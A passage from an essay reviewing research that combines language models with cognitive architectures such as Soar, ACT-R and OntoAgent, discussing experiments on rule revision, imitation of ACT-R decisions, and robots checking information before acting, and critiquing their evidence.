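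The experiment does give good evidence that running the rules and criticising the results helps. Without the critic, the success rate fell by 23 percentage points, and the programs needed thousands of times more decisions than the minimum. In one case, the 17th version of the model's program predicted the result of each move and prohibited any move that led back to an earlier position. The programs written in one attempt could not be revised in this way.

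Running a program also exposes many wrong rules before anyone relies on them. This is easy with a puzzle, because it is clear whether the jug contains 1 litre. CogRec has no equally clear test for its recommendations. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks are often less well defined, and that repeated revision takes a lot of resources and does not always improve the rules.

### Training a model on ACT-R's decisions

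In *LLM-ACTR*, Wu, Oltramari and colleagues instead use ACT-R as a teacher and have the language model make the final decision. They chose this arrangement because ACT-R models cannot accept ordinary language as input and do not easily transfer to new problems.

Their ACT-R model decides whether a factory should save time in assembly or in the stage before it. It can use a novice, intermediate or expert strategy, and it learns which to choose by updating the utilities of its rules. In one run, a poor decision lowered the utility of a novice rule from 3 to 1.96, which made the model more likely to use a different strategy next time.

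Wu and colleagues used 2,012 of these decision trials to train Llama-2 7B, a small language model from 2023. They also converted records of ACT-R's reasoning into a list of numbers and added it to the activations in an early layer of the model. The trained model reads a description of a factory and chooses between the two stages.

The language model's score was the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the choice ACT-R had made, so a lower score is better. On new problems, training improved the score from 0.904 to 0.65. A coin toss would score −ln 0.5, or 0.69, so the trained model predicted ACT-R's choices only slightly better than chance. Adding the record of ACT-R's reasoning to the training data improved the score only slightly over training on its decisions alone.

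Even a much better score would show only that the language model can imitate ACT-R's decisions, not that it has ACT-R's goal buffer or utilities. The test is also weak evidence that the model's decisions are humanlike, because it compared them with ACT-R's decisions and not with people's.

### Does self-monitoring come with scale?

In *Why Cognitive Robotics Matters*, Oruganti, Nirenburg and colleagues (2026) argue that making a language model larger will not teach it to check its own knowledge, because metacognitive control comes from a system's architecture. They tested this with their robot system HARMONIC, which uses neither ACT-R nor Soar. Its reasoning component is OntoAgent, a cognitive architecture that some of them developed.

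In one scenario, a ship's mechanic reports an overheating engine and later asks the robot to fetch a new thermostat. Before acting, OntoAgent checks whether it has all the information it needs. It has no information about what the thermostat looks like, so it asks the mechanic.

Oruganti and colleagues replaced OntoAgent with each of six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model had five trials with only its own knowledge and five in which it could look up OntoAgent's procedures in plain English:

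| Result | Own knowledge | Procedures available |
|---|---|---|
| Acted before checking the necessary information | 100% | 60% |
| Invented features of the thermostat | 100% | 57% |
| Chose the right kind of search | 57% | 93% |
| Completed the task | 47% | 83% |

Models that had the procedures did not always follow them. Opus 4.6 looked up the procedure for fetching an object in 80% of trials but never followed it. The models expressed uncertainty more often when they had the procedures, but invented just as many facts in their diagnoses.

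These failures are serious, but they are limited evidence about scaling. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, improved more than any other, while the larger Gemini 3 Pro did not improve. The experiment used one scenario and five trials per condition, so these differences could easily be particular to this task. It also did not compare successive generations of models, and stronger models have appeared since.

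Oruganti and colleagues also used their own system's behaviour in this scenario as the standard for the language models, so the comparison guaranteed OntoAgent perfect scores. For example, they rewarded models for suggesting causes of the overheating before reading the engine's service log, although a good mechanic might read the log first.

A scaffold could prevent some of the failures by blocking a fetch command until the agent has recorded the object's appearance and location. Oruganti and colleagues object that adding such checks gradually rebuilds a cognitive architecture. They may be right, but then developers could add the missing control one check at a time. The experiment does not show that a complete architecture has to take over the model's other decisions.

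### Are the hybrids worth building?

The best case for a hybrid comes from Kirk and colleagues' robot. Its goals describe a state of the world, so the robot can compare them with what it perceives instead of relying on a language model's report that the work is done. It can then repeat the task without querying the model again. A programmer can also read the rules in a Soar hybrid and see, for instance, that one of them prohibits returning to an earlier position. However, none of these papers tests whether reading the rules helps people find mistakes.

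A hybrid can also take a lot of work to build. *From Language to Action* (2026) notes that traditional architectures usually need many specialised components and a lot of hand-built knowledge, which makes them hard to adapt to different robots. It therefore investigates using a language-model agent as the core of the system. Kirk and colleagues' agent learned new goals quickly, but it already had a language parser, planning knowledge and information about which objects it could grasp.

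The experiments with Soar and ACT-R also cover narrow tasks and mostly compare the hybrids with older models or with models that get a single attempt. None includes a current coding agent. Such an agent could write Soar rules, run them, read the errors and revise its work, which is most of what Yuan and colleagues' system does. It could also write an ordinary program for tidying the kitchen and save it for reuse.

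A fairer test would give a hybrid and a coding agent the same language model, tools and budget, and have both do a varied set of tasks twice. Researchers could plant some wrong answers in the first round and count how many mistakes each agent repeated in the second. That would show whether Soar's rules make errors easier to correct or just make the hybrid repeat them faster.
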